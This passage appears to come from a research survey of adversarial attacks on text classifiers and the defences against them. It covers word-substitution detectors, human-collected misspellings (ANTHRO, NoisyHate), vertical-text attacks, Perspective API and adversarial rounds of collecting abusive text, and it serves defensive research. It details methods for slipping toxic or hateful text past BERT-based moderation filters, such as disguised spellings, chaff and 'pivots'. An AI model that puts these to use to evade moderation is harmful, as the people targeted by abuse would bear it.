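FGWS depends on word frequency, unlike Hauser and colleagues' defence. The words people substitute are closer in frequency to the originals than the words algorithms substitute, so a detector tuned to algorithmic attacks should miss more human edits.

The invented sentence from the last section, "A dull script leaves the talented cast stranded", shows why. Suppose that "dull" occurs 1,100 times in the training data, "drab" 150 times and "jejune" three times, and that replacing "dull" with either of the other words flips the label to positive. If δ is 3, or about 20 occurrences, FGWS might replace "jejune" with "boring", and confidence in "positive" would fall from 53% to 2%. But "drab" is too common to replace. If the other words in the sentence are also too common, X′ is identical to X, so the difference is zero and no choice of γ will catch the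 attack.

It is hard to say how many more human edits the detector would miss. The threshold applies to the substitute's own frequency, not to the gap in frequency between it and the original word, and a common word can have a fairly common substitute even when that gap is large. People also chose some rare substitutes, and one rare word is enough to expose an attack if the flipped label depends on it.

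No one seems to have tested the prediction on human examples. Mozes and colleagues did not run a detector on the crowdworkers' texts, although the texts and the code for FGWS are public. A test would take little work, but it would be imprecise because only about 80 human texts flipped the label, and fewer than 50 of those also kept their sentiment. With so few texts, a test could distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 80%, but not 70% from 80%.

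Evidence on attacks that use only common words is also limited. In a preliminary experiment, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much less effective because they had fewer candidates. The researchers left open how well FGWS would detect the attacks that succeeded.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran FGWS on four attacks against BERT, including the stricter version of TextFooler built by Morris and colleagues. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

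| Attack | IMDb (%) | News (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 88.2 | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| TextFooler | 84.6 | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Stricter TextFooler | 72.6 | 63.8 | too few successes |
| BAE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 34.7 |

Yoo and colleagues attribute the lower scores for BAE and the stricter TextFooler to the detector's reliance on rare words. This is doubtful for BAE, because Hauser and colleagues found that its typical substitute occurred only four times in the news training data, compared with 18 times for TextFooler's. BAE may evade detection for another reason, such as producing word fragments like "liest" that have no synonym for FGWS to use. The low scores for BAE therefore only weakly support the prediction about people.

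BERT-Attack, which also takes its substitutes from BERT, would make a better test, but Yoo and colleagues did not include it in their benchmark. According to Hauser and colleagues, the median word it replaced occurred 585 times in the news data, and the median substitute 344 times. On Yelp the figures were 4,521 and 3,398. These differences are about as small as those in human attacks, yet BERT-Attack succeeded 79% of the time on news and 93% on Yelp. Common words can evidently fool a classifier, although few of BERT-Attack's substitutions preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues suspect that its loose constraints let it find effective common words, while stricter attacks have to use words that are rare in the classifier's training data.

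People can also evade FGWS by misspelling words, as many do in online comments. A misspelling is rare, but the detector also has to find a synonym for it. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives no FGWS scores for two attacks that alter characters because the detector couldn't find synonyms for some of the altered words.

### Detectors that use other signs

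Newer detectors rely less on rarity. Yoo and colleagues' own method uses the list of numbers that a classifier computes for a text just before it chooses a label. It learns which combinations of numbers are typical of ordinary texts in each class and flags texts whose numbers are unlikely. On IMDb it caught 93.8% of BAE's attacks on BERT, compared with 62.1% for FGWS, but it needs access to the classifier's internal computations.

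*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent alternative, needs only two queries to the classifier. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained partly to spot words that another model had replaced. The detector masks the five words in a text that look most like replacements to ELECTRA. It flags the text if masking them changes the classifier's confidence in its first prediction by more than about 30 percentage points.

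Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on the same four attacks as Yoo and colleagues. On IMDb, it detected between 96.3% and 98.5% of the texts from each attack. It checked 2,444 news texts in 35 seconds, while FGWS took 78 seconds.

RTD-Guard might detect human attacks better than FGWS does, because a common word can still look out of place. ELECTRA learned to spot plausible replacements chosen by another language model, so it can flag words that aren't as rare as "odoriferous". But people can choose words that fit the context, and "drab" is a natural description of a script. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only against algorithms, so their high scores don't show how well it detects attacks written by people.

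### Provoking false alarms

A defender could try to catch more human edits by raising δ, so that FGWS also replaces fairly common words, or by lowering γ. Either change would probably cause more false alarms, which an attacker can also exploit. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that makes the detector raise an alarm while the classifier still gives the correct label. The attacker aims to waste moderators' time and persuade them that the detector is unreliable.

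RedHerring adds words to a text, so it isn't a word-substitution attack. It starts at the most salient word, uses BERT to find words that could stand next to it, and tries adding them one at a time. If an added word triggers the detector without changing the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the word that brings the detector closest to triggering and moves on to the next position.

Rusert tested RedHerring on news and three sets of film reviews, against three detectors:

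| Detector | What it checks | Average fall in detection accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | whether replacing rare words lowers confidence | 62.3 |
| UAPAD | whether a small disturbance changes the label | 39.0 |
| WDR | how the classifier reacts when each word is removed | 38.7 |

On IMDb reviews classified by RoBERTa, the accuracy of FGWS fell from 92.1% to 21.6%, while RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Rusert counts every FGWS alarm here as an error because the classifier labels the text correctly, even though an algorithm has altered it.

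Rusert suggests that FGWS suffers most partly because it ignores frequent words and words without synonyms. That would explain missed attacks better than false alarms, since the detector can't raise an alarm if it replaces nothing. The low alarm threshold seems a more likely cause. Rusert set this threshold, γ, to 0.05, so the attack only had to add a word whose replacement lowered the classifier's confidence by more than five percentage points.

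Three annotators then saw texts with the classifier's label and the detector's output, and judged whether an attack was under way. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts attacked by PWWS, but on only 41% of those attacked by RedHerring. The figures are uncertain because there were only 40 texts of each kind, but the gap between unaltered texts and those attacked by RedHerring is large.

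Rusert proposes ignoring a detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident. Ordinary attacks often make the classifier unsure, whereas RedHerring is designed to leave its prediction intact. With a confidence threshold of about 90%, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring's news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

An attacker who knew this rule could keep editing until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. Yoo and colleagues tried a similar tactic against their own detector, continuing each attack after the label had flipped. When TextFooler attacked RoBERTa, this raised the average number of queries from 625 to 786.

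## Misspellings collected from online comments

People who want to get a comment past a filter often change the spelling of a word, as in "Russ!an" or "suic1de". Readers can still understand the word easily, but the classifier may not recognize it. The habit is older than the internet, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, compares it to Aesopian language, the coded writing that became popular under totalitarian regimes.

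In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected misspellings from online comments and used them to build an attack called ANTHRO. It replaces words only with spellings that someone has already written.

These spellings aren't strictly human attack data, because people didn't necessarily write them to make a particular classifier fail. Some are attempts to evade a filter, but others are jokes, emphasis or typing errors. Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), who used the same method to build a searchable database called *CRYPTEXT*, looked at tweets from November 2021. Of the tweets found by searching for "democrats", 67% were negative, compared with 87% when the search included altered spellings such as "democRATs". Many of these writers probably changed the spelling to add an insult rather than to hide one from a filter.

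### How ANTHRO finds its spellings

ANTHRO draws on 18.3 million texts. About 12.7 million are comments from online news, and most of the rest come from Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and a search engine. The method has four steps:

1. It splits the texts into words, keeping the capitals, and gives each word a sound code. The code extends Soundex, an old method for matching records by sound, which keeps a word's first letter, skips the vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit. The extended code also treats look-alike characters as equal, such as "l" and "1" or "a" and "@", and it can keep more than one opening letter.
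2. It stores the words in hash tables, which return every word with a given code in a single look-up. When the code keeps two opening letters, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both have the code DI630.
3. To find substitutes for a word, it looks up the word's code and keeps only the entries within a maximum edit distance, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other.
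4. It uses a greedy search like TextFooler's, replacing one word at a time until the label changes.

If c(w) is the sound code of word w, e(t, w) the edit distance between t and w, and d the limit, the candidates for w are

P(w) = {t : c(t) = c(w) and e(t, w) ≤ d}.

"Republikan" is one edit away from "republican", so it falls within a limit of 1 edit. "Dirrrty" is two edits from "dirty", so finding it requires a limit of at least 2. In an example from Le, Ye and colleagues, a search for "republicans" with a limit of 1 returns "repubLIEcans" but not "republic@@ns". A higher limit finds more disguised spellings but also more unrelated words.

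Words with similar sounds and spellings can have different meanings. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, point out that the method treats "maim" and "mam" as two spellings of the same word. An attack that swapped them would replace one English word with another, much as TextFooler does, but without checking that they are related.

### Success against abuse classifiers

Le, Lee and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They compared ANTHRO with three algorithms that generate their own misspellings. VIPER adds accents to letters, DeepWordBug uses look-alike characters, and TextBugger imitates typing errors by swapping, dropping or replacing letters.

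They also tested three ways to normalise, or clean up, a text before it is classified. The first removes accents, the second replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, and the third runs NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. VIPER flipped nearly every RoBERTa prediction on raw text but no more than 17% after accents were removed. DeepWordBug's success rate fell to 6% or less after look-alike characters were replaced. TextBugger and ANTHRO remained effective against all three. The table gives success rates for both and for ANTHROβ, which combines them by picking from both attacks' candidates.

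| Attack | Normalisation | BERT: toxic comments (%) | BERT: hate speech (%) | BERT: cyberbullying (%) | RoBERTa: toxic comments (%) | RoBERTa: hate speech (%) | RoBERTa: cyberbullying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | none added | 76 | 94 | 78 | 77 | 87 | 72 |
| ANTHRO | none added | 72 | 82 | 71 | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| ANTHROβ | none added | 82 | 97 | 88 | 91 | 97 | 89 |
| TextBugger | all three | 73 | 64 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 66 |
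| ANTHRO | all three | 65 | 64 | 60 | 80 | 91 | 82 |
| ANTHROβ | all three | 85 | 79 | 84 | 88 | 93 | 91 |

The combined version achieved the paper's headline success rates, averaging about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa over the three tasks with full normalisation. ANTHRO alone averaged 63% and 84%, and TextBugger averaged 69% and 64%.

The collected spellings did worse than the invented ones against BERT but much better against RoBERTa. Le, Lee and colleagues attribute this to capital letters. Their version of BERT converts all text to lower case, so "democRATs" becomes "democrats", while RoBERTa treats them as different words. A defender could probably remove much of this advantage by training and running RoBERTa on lower-case text.

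The spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Correctors such as NeuSpell learn from lists of common misspellings or from random changes to letters, which resemble TextBugger's edits. The misspellings ANTHRO takes from online comments vary more. ANTHRO also tries many spellings of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses.

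The combined version comes close to the direct test that nobody seems to have run for word choices. With full normalisation, adding the collected spellings to TextBugger raised its average success rate by 14 points against BERT and 27 against RoBERTa. But this may not be because people wrote the spellings. The attack picks the most damaging candidate for each word, so almost any longer list would make it stronger. A fairer test would also have run TextBugger with an equal number of extra machine-made spellings.

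### Whether readers prefer the collected spellings

Le, Lee and colleagues had both algorithms attack BERT on 200 toxic comments and kept the comments on which both succeeded. They showed judges each original with its two altered versions and asked which version better preserved the meaning. In a separate task, they asked which was more likely to have been written by a person. Judges could also say they couldn't decide. Some were crowdworkers and others professional annotators used to toxic text. In the table, 0.5 would mean no preference, and higher scores favour ANTHRO or the combined version over TextBugger.

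| Attack compared with TextBugger | Judges | Preserves meaning | Looks human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | crowdworkers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| ANTHRO | professionals | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ANTHROβ | crowdworkers | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ANTHROβ | professionals | 0.68 | 0.73 |

All eight preferences are statistically significant, although each rests on only about 40 to 50 observations. Examples make the judges' preferences easy to understand. ANTHRO produced "faiilure" where TextBugger produced "faioure", and "gaarbage" where TextBugger produced "garage", which is a different word.

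Some judges also relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, or searched Reddit to see whether people used a spelling. Since ANTHRO took some of its spellings from Reddit, these judges were partly checking where the spelling came from. That is a reasonable way to test whether a spelling came from a person, but it is weak evidence of whether an unsuspecting reader would notice it.

The questions were also comparative, so the results don't give a validity rate, because a judge can prefer the better of two poor versions. Nobody asked the judges whether the altered comment was still toxic, which is the label the classifier was supposed to get right.

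In a separate check, Le, Lee and colleagues searched online news comments for the generated spellings and found 55.7% of ANTHRO's and 7.1% of TextBugger's. ANTHRO's high share is expected, because it can only produce spellings that someone has written, and most of the texts it draws on are news comments. TextBugger's low share is more informative, since it means that a classifier that resists TextBugger may have learned to handle errors that people seldom make.

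### Retraining and reading by sound

Le, Lee and colleagues tested two defences, the first of which was adversarial training. They assumed that a defender wouldn't have the attacker's list of spellings, so they extracted a new list from 34 million other news comments. They used this list to alter the training texts, added one altered text for each original, and trained BERT further on the combined set.

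The second defence was a classifier that converts each word into its sound code and passes the codes, instead of the spelling, to a small convolutional network, which learns to recognise short sequences of them. "Faiilure" has the same consonants in the same order as "failure", so the network receives the same code for both.

| Classifier | ANTHRO's success rate (%) | ANTHROβ's success rate (%) |
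|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71–82 | 82–97 |
| BERT with all three kinds of normalisation | 60–65 | 79–85 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 30–41 | 67–72 |
| Sound-based network | 2–15 | 84–92 |

The ranges cover the three tasks. Both defences worked well against ANTHRO alone, and much better than normalisation did. The gain from adversarial training is far larger than what Jin and colleagues got from training on TextFooler's texts. One likely reason is that people reuse each other's spellings, so a defender who collects enough comments will have seen many of the attacker's substitutes, whereas an algorithm that searches a whole vocabulary repeats its substitutes less often.

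The combined attack still beat both defences. The sound-based network gave almost no protection against it, because TextBugger's edits often change the sound. For example, "faioure" lacks the "l" of "failure", so it has a different code. A sound-based network also cannot distinguish real words that share a code, which could cause errors on ordinary text.

Adversarial training held up better. It reduced the combined attack's success rate on every task, even though the retraining used only human misspellings and the attack could also use TextBugger's. A defender could add TextBugger's misspellings to the training data too, but these results don't cover that.

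The right defence for a website depends on which attackers it expects. If most evasive comments come from people who type disguised words from memory, the figures for ANTHRO alone are more relevant, though even these overstate the risk, because ANTHRO can query the classifier repeatedly to find the spelling that works best. If attackers use software, the figures for the combined attack are more relevant.

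### One misspelled word per comment

*NoisyHate* tests how much damage a single collected misspelling does. Ye and colleagues took comments from a public dataset of toxic text and trained a BERT model to find the most important word in each. They replaced that word with a spelling from ANTHRO, producing 2,120 altered sentences. Because repeated letters dominate ANTHRO's collection, the team sampled the rarer kinds of spelling more heavily.

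Five crowdworkers then compared each altered sentence with the original. They had to click on the changed word before rating, from 1 to 5, how well the new spelling could replace the old one. Ye and colleagues discarded 413 sentences because workers failed to find the change. They kept 1,339 of the remaining 1,707 as high-quality alterations.

More than a fifth of the rated sentences therefore failed, although every spelling came from real text. A spelling that makes sense in its original context can confuse readers elsewhere. Workers kept 88.8% of the sentences with a pun in capitals, such as "repubLIEcans", but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters.

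The researchers also ran four spelling correctors on the sentences. The table shows how often each restored the original word.

| Kind of spelling | Example | Google (%) | Bing (%) | pyspellchecker (%) | NeuSpell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | stuppppid | 69.8 | 40.6 | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Missing letters | stupd | 75.1 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Special characters | 5tupid | 32.2 | 42.6 | 80.9 | 44.8 |
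| Mixed capitals | sTuPId | 93.4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 86.7 |
| Capitals that form a pun | repubLIEcans | 95.4 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| All | | 75.5 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 58.3 |

The scores for capitals overstate how well the correctors fix unusual capitalization, because Ye and colleagues converted the correctors' output to lower case before checking it. A corrector that left "sTuPId" unchanged would be marked correct. Converting text to lower case can also remove an insult, since "democRATs" becomes "democrats".

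NeuSpell, the corrector used in the ANTHRO experiments, came last. It restored fewer than a third of the words with repeated letters, the most common kind of misspelling in ANTHRO's collection. pyspellchecker, which simply picks a frequent word within a small edit distance, restored far more of both the words with repeated letters and those with special characters, so a different corrector might have reduced the attack's success more. *CRYPTEXT* offers a corrector designed for such text, which looks up standard words with the same sound and uses a masked language model to choose the one that best fits the sentence. Le, Ye and colleagues also suggest treating a disguised word as a warning sign in itself, since it may reveal what the writer intended.

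### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores the toxicity of a comment from 0 to 1. For years researchers tested attacks on it because large publishers used it to moderate comments. The results below are from 2022 and 2023, and the versions tested no longer exist.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective classified 81.4% of the original *NoisyHate* sentences as toxic and 67.2% of the altered versions. Changing one word therefore hid about one in six of the comments that Perspective would otherwise have caught. BERT was next best on the altered sentences, with 55.7%. All the sentences were toxic, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

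Le, Lee and colleagues changed more of each text, replacing randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments with collected misspellings. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a quarter of the words and to 0.82 when they replaced half. They call this score precision, but it is presumably the share of comments that Perspective detected as toxic, because the test included only toxic comments. The score of their own BERT classifier stayed fairly steady after adversarial training.

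Perspective's score fell to 0.12 when the combined attack chose which words to change and how to spell them. Human-written misspellings placed at random did modest damage, even when they replaced half the words. Most of the attack's strength came from searching for the changes that hurt the classifier most, although the search could also use spellings generated by TextBugger. The people who first wrote the human misspellings had no such search, so the 0.12 is little evidence of how often they got past Perspective.

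The service also changed over time. Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences from earlier papers, and all four scored higher than when those papers appeared. For example, misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" once reduced a sentence's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in 2022 the altered sentence scored 0.88. Jigsaw may have trained the model on such spellings or simply on more comments.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that scores from different dates can't be compared because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the attacks. Hartmann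 and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but an attack needs a score for every new spelling.

### A disguise that a researcher imagined

ANTHRO starts from what people wrote. Rusert (2024), in *VertAttack*, started from what people could write. Classifiers read text as a single line of characters, while a person can also read downwards. VertAttack finds the most salient word and writes it vertically:

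```
a d script
  u
  l
  l
```

VertAttack repeats this with more words until the classifier misclassifies the text. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 6.7% and RoBERTa's from 88.6% to 25.8%. When the altered texts were tested on classifiers that VertAttack had not queried, accuracy averaged 47%, compared with 66.5% for BERT-Attack and 78.1% for TextBugger. On 260 offensive posts, VertAttack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 1.3%.

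People classified the altered reviews almost as accurately as the originals. Rusert showed 100 altered reviews to crowdworkers, with three workers per review, and didn't tell them to read downwards. The majority label was correct for 77% of the altered reviews, compared with 81% of the originals. Validity is high because the attack doesn't replace any words. However, the workers saw the texts as images, which preserve the layout. Many websites strip extra spaces and line breaks, which would scatter the letters of the vertical word.

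Removing surplus spaces helps the classifier only a little, and even less if the attacker knows about it. A program that puts the vertical letters back together restores accuracy to between 83% and 88%. To counter the program, Rusert filled some of the empty space with random letters, which he calls chaff. With chaff in 30% of the gaps, BERT's accuracy fell to 39.8% even when the program was used.

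At least one of the three workers gave the correct label for 83% of these texts, but if three people guessed between two labels, at least one would be correct 87.5% of the time. Rusert is therefore wrong to conclude from the 83% that the texts are still readable. The majority was right for only 47% of the texts with chaff, no better than guessing, so the version of the attack that defeats the best defence is no longer valid.

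Rusert describes VertAttack as a simulation of what people might do and acknowledges that no dataset collects vertical attacks by people. The experiment shows that the tactic works against classifiers, but not that anyone uses it. People did use the spellings in ANTHRO, but it is unknown whether those spellings deceived a filter when they were posted.

### Later collections and newer classifiers

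Few researchers have since collected disguised words from real users. The *NoisyHate* sentences are public, but Le, Lee and colleagues withheld ANTHRO's full dictionary to prevent misuse and offered access case by case. ANTHRO's sound code was also designed for English.

Writers also disguise offensive words in other languages. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) covers Chinese texts that replace such words with similar sounds, written as other characters, Latin initials or numbers. In one example, the writer calls someone "boiling stuff", which in Chinese sounds like the word for worthless trash. Both versions consist of ordinary characters, so a spelling corrector that looks for unknown words would find nothing to fix. The dataset also contains harmless wordplay, such as "I'm not Miss Li" for "I don't understand", which a classifier would get wrong if it treated every sound-alike as abuse.

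Newer tests of moderation systems often use invented disguises for offensive text. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch, used the language model GPT-4o to disguise 50 offensive fragments. The instructions covered added punctuation, spaces, asterisks, phonetic spellings and reversed letters. Several of these resemble methods people use, but the model's spellings may not match those that Twitch users prefer.

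*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) is the closest recent test on large language models. It studies algospeak, wording that people change to avoid moderation. Its 700 examples disguise each of 20 sentences in seven ways at five strengths. As the disguises became stronger, seven language models detected them less often, but also became less able to understand the disguised term. This suggests a limit on how far a writer can go before the message is lost. But the experiment used language models in place of human readers, and people who know a community's habits may understand spellings that a model can't. The paper also acknowledges that its examples may not reflect the algospeak people actually use. Running the *NoisyHate* sentences through the same seven models would be an easy way to test whether spellings from real comments still evade detection.

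## Repeated human attacks on abuse detectors

Researchers can go beyond misspellings that people happened to post by asking people to fool a particular classifier. At least three teams have done this with detectors of abusive language, retraining the classifier on the collected texts and then asking people to attack the new version. Participants could write their own texts, so they weren't limited to replacing words.

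### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labelled safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one that people shouldn't send in a friendly chat with someone they just met online.

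Workers could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each. After each attempt, they saw the predicted label but no confidence score or saliency map. Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks, which the researchers added to the training data before the next round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. This rule made little difference because fewer than 1% of the messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original.

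The share of messages that succeeded fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third.

Dinan and colleagues also collected a control set of 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The original classifier missed 42% of a test sample of these, so many ordinary offensive messages would have counted as successful attacks. Deliberate attempts to fool the classifier raised the share it missed to 74%.

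### How the attacks differed from ordinary abuse

Annotators compared 100 ordinary offensive messages with 100 attacks from the first round, without knowing which was which:

| Feature | Ordinary messages (%) | Attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13 | 0 |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12 | 5 |
| Negation | 12 | 23 |
| Figurative language | 11 | 19 |
| Requires knowledge of the world | 8 | 14 |
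| Sarcasm | 3 | 6 |

One attack used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Others relied on readers knowing certain facts, for example that many cultures object to eating cats.

With only 100 messages of each kind, the differences in figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm could be due to chance. The differences in profanity and negation are more certain because automatic counts over all the messages show the same pattern. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of ordinary messages and in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the attacks in the three rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and in 9.8% of third-round attacks.

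These figures describe only attacks that succeeded. The classifier probably caught most messages with swear words, so profanity would be rare among the successes even if workers had often tried it. Dinan and colleagues didn't compare successful and failed attacks, so it's unclear which features helped attacks succeed.

### Training on attacks or on ordinary messages

The control set allows a direct comparison between two classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments and 2,400 new offensive messages, which were attacks for one classifier and ordinary offensive messages for the other. For every offensive message, the researchers added nine safe ones taken from small talk between strangers. The F1 scores below are for the offensive class, and each round's test set contains 100 attacks.

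| Classifier | Wikipedia comments (F1) | Ordinary messages (F1) | Round 1 attacks caught (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 58 | 20 | 8 |
| With attacks | 78.0 | 83.7 | 86 | 59 | 50 |

The original classifier scores zero on the attacks because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled it. Training on more ordinary data was enough to catch over half of the first-round attacks, but it helped little in later rounds. The classifier trained on attacks did far better on the later attacks, and the number of new examples can't explain the difference.

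The classifier trained on attacks also raised more false alarms. On the test of ordinary messages, it caught 275 of the 300 offensive ones, compared with 256 for the control, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 82 of the 2,700 safe ones, compared with 26. The workers' attacks were all offensive messages written to look safe. Training on safe messages that looked offensive might have reduced the false alarms.

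Two differences besides strategy could have contributed to the result. Workers in the attack condition received a random topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, for half of their messages, and the paper doesn't mention topics for the control. The attacks were also selected for being hard to classify. Training a third classifier on only ordinary messages that had fooled the original would show whether the messages need to be deliberate attacks.

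### Attacks that depend on the conversation

Dinan and colleagues then gave workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. One example is insulting only in context. A speaker mentions working at a gas station, and the other tells them they need to follow their dream of not working in one.

Workers found this easier than the third round, averaging 2.89 points out of five instead of 1.6. The paper also reports that 76.8% of their messages succeeded, but this doesn't match the average score. With two attempts per point, that success rate would yield about 4.7 points.

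The team collected 3,000 of these replies and trained classifiers on them. The best one reached an F1 score of 66.4 when given both the reply and the earlier conversation, marked off from each other, and 59.0 when given only the reply.

### Four rounds against a hate speech classifier

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues ran a larger project on hate speech, which they defined as abuse that targets a group's characteristics, such as religion or ethnic origin. They hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers, and two experts supervised the annotators. To fool the classifier, the annotators wrote hateful texts that looked harmless and harmless texts that looked hateful. They produced 41,255 texts, of which 54% were hateful.

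The first target classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 11 older datasets with about 469,000 texts. In the first round, annotators followed their own ideas. In the second, the researchers gave them strategies called pivots, drawn from earlier research on what classifiers get wrong. In the third, annotators looked for real hateful posts to use as inspiration, but had to change them substantially. In the fourth, each annotator also had a particular group to focus on.

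The ten pivots for hateful texts included burying the attack in a long or convoluted sentence, opening with a friendly clause and then undermining it, asking a rhetorical question, and using positive words such as "love". Three involved misspellings. Another was choosing rare insults, which is closer to what automated attacks do than to what the crowdworkers who edited film reviews did. The 12 pivots for harmless texts included quoting hate to condemn it, swearing without abusing anyone, and criticising an object, as in "this cup is totally rubbish".

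Researchers assigned the pivots, so their presence in the data doesn't show that people would choose them. The paper doesn't give an error rate for each pivot. Annotators did come up with one strategy themselves, which was to reuse a sentence pattern that had worked, with a different group each time. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates after the second round because a classifier learns them easily.

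From the second round on, half of the texts were contrasting edits. An annotator changed an existing text as little as possible to flip its correct label, for example by replacing a mention of a minority group with "the local council" or by negating the attack. As with obstinate adversarial examples, the classifier fails if its prediction stays the same.

### Error rates by round

The error rate is the share of annotators' texts that the current classifier got wrong:

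| Round | Task | Texts | All (%) | Hateful texts (%) | Harmless texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators' own ideas | 11,157 | 54.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| 2 | Pivots and edits | 9,996 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| 3 | Real posts as inspiration, and edits | 9,950 | 27.8 | 35.1 | 20.5 |
| 4 | Real posts about an assigned group, and edits | 10,152 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 23.7 |

The paper's main text swaps the hateful and harmless figures for the first and last rounds, but only the order shown here gives the overall rate of 54.7%.

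Vidgen and colleagues think the falling error rate understates the classifier's improvement, because annotators became more skilled. But the rate might also overstate it, because annotators made the contrasting edits without seeing the classifier's predictions, and these edits first appeared in the second round, when the error rate fell most. Separate error rates for edits and original texts would show how much this mattered.

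Explicit abuse was the easiest to detect. Threats fooled the classifier 18.2% of the time, implicit hostility 46.4%, and support for hateful people, groups or events 55.4%.

### Results on HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a separate test for such classifiers. Its 3,728 short texts are in 29 groups, each testing one ability, such as recognising a threat or a misspelled insult. Eleven groups contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. The team chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work for organisations that deal with online hate.

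The classifiers they tested did badly on the harmless texts. Two BERT models correctly labelled only 12% to 13% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, and Perspective only 3.8%. When a text quoted hate to condemn it, Perspective was right 15.6% of the time.

The first classifier in Vidgen and colleagues' project had an accuracy of 60% on HateCheck, and the last, which they had trained on the first three rounds, reached 95%. Perspective, the best of the earlier systems, reached 77%. The last classifier was about equally accurate on hateful and harmless texts, at 95% and 93%.

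But HateCheck is not a fully independent test. Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects, and Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that their pivots exploit many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. They found 21 texts that appear in both datasets once capitals and punctuation are removed. That is too few to explain the gain, but the shared weaknesses could explain much of it.

### Human strategies or simply better data

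Training on the annotators' texts might have helped because they contained strategies missing from the older data. It might also have helped simply by adding more texts with better labels. Vidgen and colleagues can't separate these effects directly because they didn't collect a control set like Dinan and colleagues' ordinary messages. They did train classifiers on single rounds, which gives some indirect evidence. The table shows results on the fourth round's test set, about half of which came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

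| Training data | Approximate number of texts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 469,000 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 only | 8,900 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 8,000 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 8,000 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 8,100 | 69.6 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1 to 3 | 494,000 | 76.0 |

The 8,000 texts from the second round were more useful than 469,000 older ones and almost as useful as all the data combined, so the amount of data clearly wasn't what mattered most. The first round, in which annotators relied on their own ingenuity, produced the least useful data on this test. Unlike the first round, the second had pivots, contrasting edits, more thorough checking and equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and any of these could explain the difference. The later rounds' test sets also contain edits, which favours classifiers trained on edits.

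Better labels probably account for part of the gain. The older datasets defined hate and toxicity differently, so the first classifier learned a mixture of definitions. HateCheck counts "You make me sick" as harmless because it doesn't target a group, whereas a dataset of toxic comments might well label it toxic. Consistently labelled texts would correct this error even if nobody had written them to fool a classifier.

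To isolate the effect of the attacks, the same annotators could write the same number of texts under the same definition and checks, but with no classifier to fool.

### A German project with equal amounts of data

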